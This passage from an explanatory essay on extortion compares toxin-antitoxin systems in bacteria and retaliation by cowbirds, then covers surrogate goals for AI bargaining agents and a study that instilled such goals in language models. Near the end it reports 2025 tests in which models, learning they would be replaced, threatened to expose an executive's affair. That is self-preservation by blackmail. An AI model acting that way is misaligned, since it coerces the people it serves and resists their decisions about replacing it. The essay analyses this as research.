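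This toxin–antitoxin system helps explain how plasmids can persist even when they slow their hosts' growth. Suppose one cell in 1,000 has lost its plasmid, and cells without plasmids multiply 5% faster per generation. After about 140 generations, its descendants would be as numerous as the cells with plasmids. If the toxin kills cells that lose the plasmid at once, they leave no descendants, and the plasmid survives in the rest of the population.

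Like the program in Mechanical Blackmail, the system punishes automatically. Once the plasmid that made the toxin is gone, nothing left in the cell can stop the punishment. But the cell receives no warning and can't choose whether to inherit the plasmid. The system therefore fits the report's definition of a threat even less well than the cowbirds' behavior does, although it shows that a punishment can spread without a brain on either side.

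Some bacteria can also escape because they carry a matching antitoxin gene on their own chromosome, so they survive if they lose the plasmid. The gene protects them by removing the harm rather than by making the punishment worse for the plasmid, much as good backups protect a company from ransomware.

### What natural selection replaces

Alice had to foresee Bob's reply, predict what kind of target he was and bind herself to punish him. Natural selection can produce similar behaviour in animals that do none of this. A tendency to destroy a host's nest can spread because birds that had it left more offspring, even if no bird expects its host to give in next time.

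Retaliating parasites will be common if past hosts usually yielded and rare if they seldom did, so the behaviour of past hosts takes the place of a prediction about the current one. It is a crude substitute, because the frequency of retaliation depends on what hosts did on average and may take many generations to change. A single warbler that always refuses won't be spared for refusing unless cowbirds can also learn to recognise that warbler.

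Inherited behaviour can also take the place of a commitment, because a bird that acts on instinct doesn't reconsider whether retaliation is worthwhile after each refusal. An angry person may not either. However, cowbirds may be more flexible, and the experiments don't show how they decide to attack.

Selection favours a disposition according to its average results, much as defenders of functional decision theory want to judge a policy. But only the results for the animal's own descendants and other relatives count, so the benefit that a stubborn warbler brings to unrelated ones does not help select for refusal. In both the magpie and the warbler experiments, hosts would have done better to yield. Animals therefore provide better evidence that something like extortion can exist without human psychology than that resisting it is beneficial.

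### Giving an artificial agent something harmless to protect

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its disposition before anyone threatens it, rather than relying on evolution to produce one. The designer could make it refuse all threats, but it may then meet an equally stubborn threatener. In 2017 Baumann proposed surrogate goals as a way to make such a clash less damaging.

Suppose Bob lets an artificial agent handle his dealings with Alice. He makes it care as much about stopping her from burning $500 of her own money as about stopping her from destroying his $10,000. Alice can now say "pay me $1,000 or I'll burn $500". Carrying out this threat would cost her the same as pressing her button, and the agent is just as likely to give in. But if the agent refuses and she goes ahead, Bob loses nothing.

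If the agent pays half the time and Alice always carries out her threats, her original threat costs Bob $5,500 on average, while the substitute costs him $500. Alice gains the same from either threat, so she has no reason to object to the change. A policy of refusal would deny her that gain, which could lead to a race to commit first.

Carrying out the substitute threat has to be as bad for Alice as carrying out the original. If destroying Bob's savings might also send her to prison, she would risk less by burning her own money, and she might threaten him more often. She also has to believe that the agent cares about the burning. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the substitute. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to yield to the original threat. But if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal, the agent would then refuse some real threats that it would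 otherwise have given in to.

A surrogate goal therefore reduces the harm from failed threats without reducing the number of threats. It would make sense only for an agent that expects some threateners to carry out their threats after a refusal, because an agent that could reliably deter everyone by refusing would do better to refuse.

### Language models facing threats

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could give language models such a goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then selected and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an expensive directory listing. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had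 a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas.

The researchers asked each model 20 times what the target should do in each scenario. A successful method would make the model yield to the substitute threat as often as it had yielded to the ordinary one, without changing its other behaviour. They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
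- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer both threats alike.
- A three-step method had the model detect a substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and answer the translation, with each step in a separate conversation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The three-step method uses separate conversations because a model may be less likely to give in if the conversation reveals that the threat is harmless. The last step's conversation contains only the ordinary threat.

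Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, the three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where an agent could stop money from burning, it changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when they didn't.

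These results show that designers can copy a model's response from one threat to another. They don't show that threateners would switch to the harmless threat, because no threatener in the experiment could choose between the two. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the model was several generations old when the paper appeared. It often refused to translate threats, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios in the three-step test.

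The models' behavior before the researchers intervened is more relevant to whether any agent would refuse blackmail. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others often yielded to pointless threats, and even strong models were often as likely to yield to these as to harmful ones.

Neither habit suited an experiment on surrogate goals, so the researchers wrote more detailed instructions. The instructions said that giving in is sometimes rational, and that the models should always yield to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones. The examples of effective threats included a kidnapper demanding $50,000 for a child and a hacker demanding $10,000 for a company's data. The baseline rates of giving in therefore partly reflect how well the models followed this advice, so they don't measure what the models would have done on their own.

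### Why language models are weak evidence about agents in general

Language models learn from human writing, which includes thrillers, news about hostages, advice against paying blackmailers and the arguments of game theorists. A model may refuse a threat because it is repeating a human rule, or give in because it is continuing a familiar kind of story. Developers also train models on human judgements of which answers are good. If human psychology shaped what people wrote about threats, a model can pick up its effects without having that psychology.

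Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a text in which someone demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread. A writer would rarely include this threat unless a character had reason to fear the bread, so a model trained on such writing may predict that the target pays. An agent that compared only the payoffs would refuse, because the bread does no harm.

Models can also learn to make threats from the same material. In tests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025, newer models from several companies worked with the emails of a fictional firm. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him if he went ahead. The tests show that models can blackmail someone without being asked to, but the emails contained everything a writer would need for a blackmail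 plot. The tests don't show whether an agent that had never read such a plot would think of the threat.

Rewording a scenario without changing its payoffs would help show whether a model is responding to the human concept of blackmail or to the payoffs themselves. If a model refused "blackmail" but accepted the same terms described as a fee, it would be responding to the human concept. Consistent answers would be some evidence that it was reasoning from the payoffs, though it could have learned that reasoning from people too.

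A better test would use agents trained only on rewards from threat games, with no human text. The result would still depend on whether their opponents also learned, and whether the agents kept refusing long enough to see if this reduced the threats.
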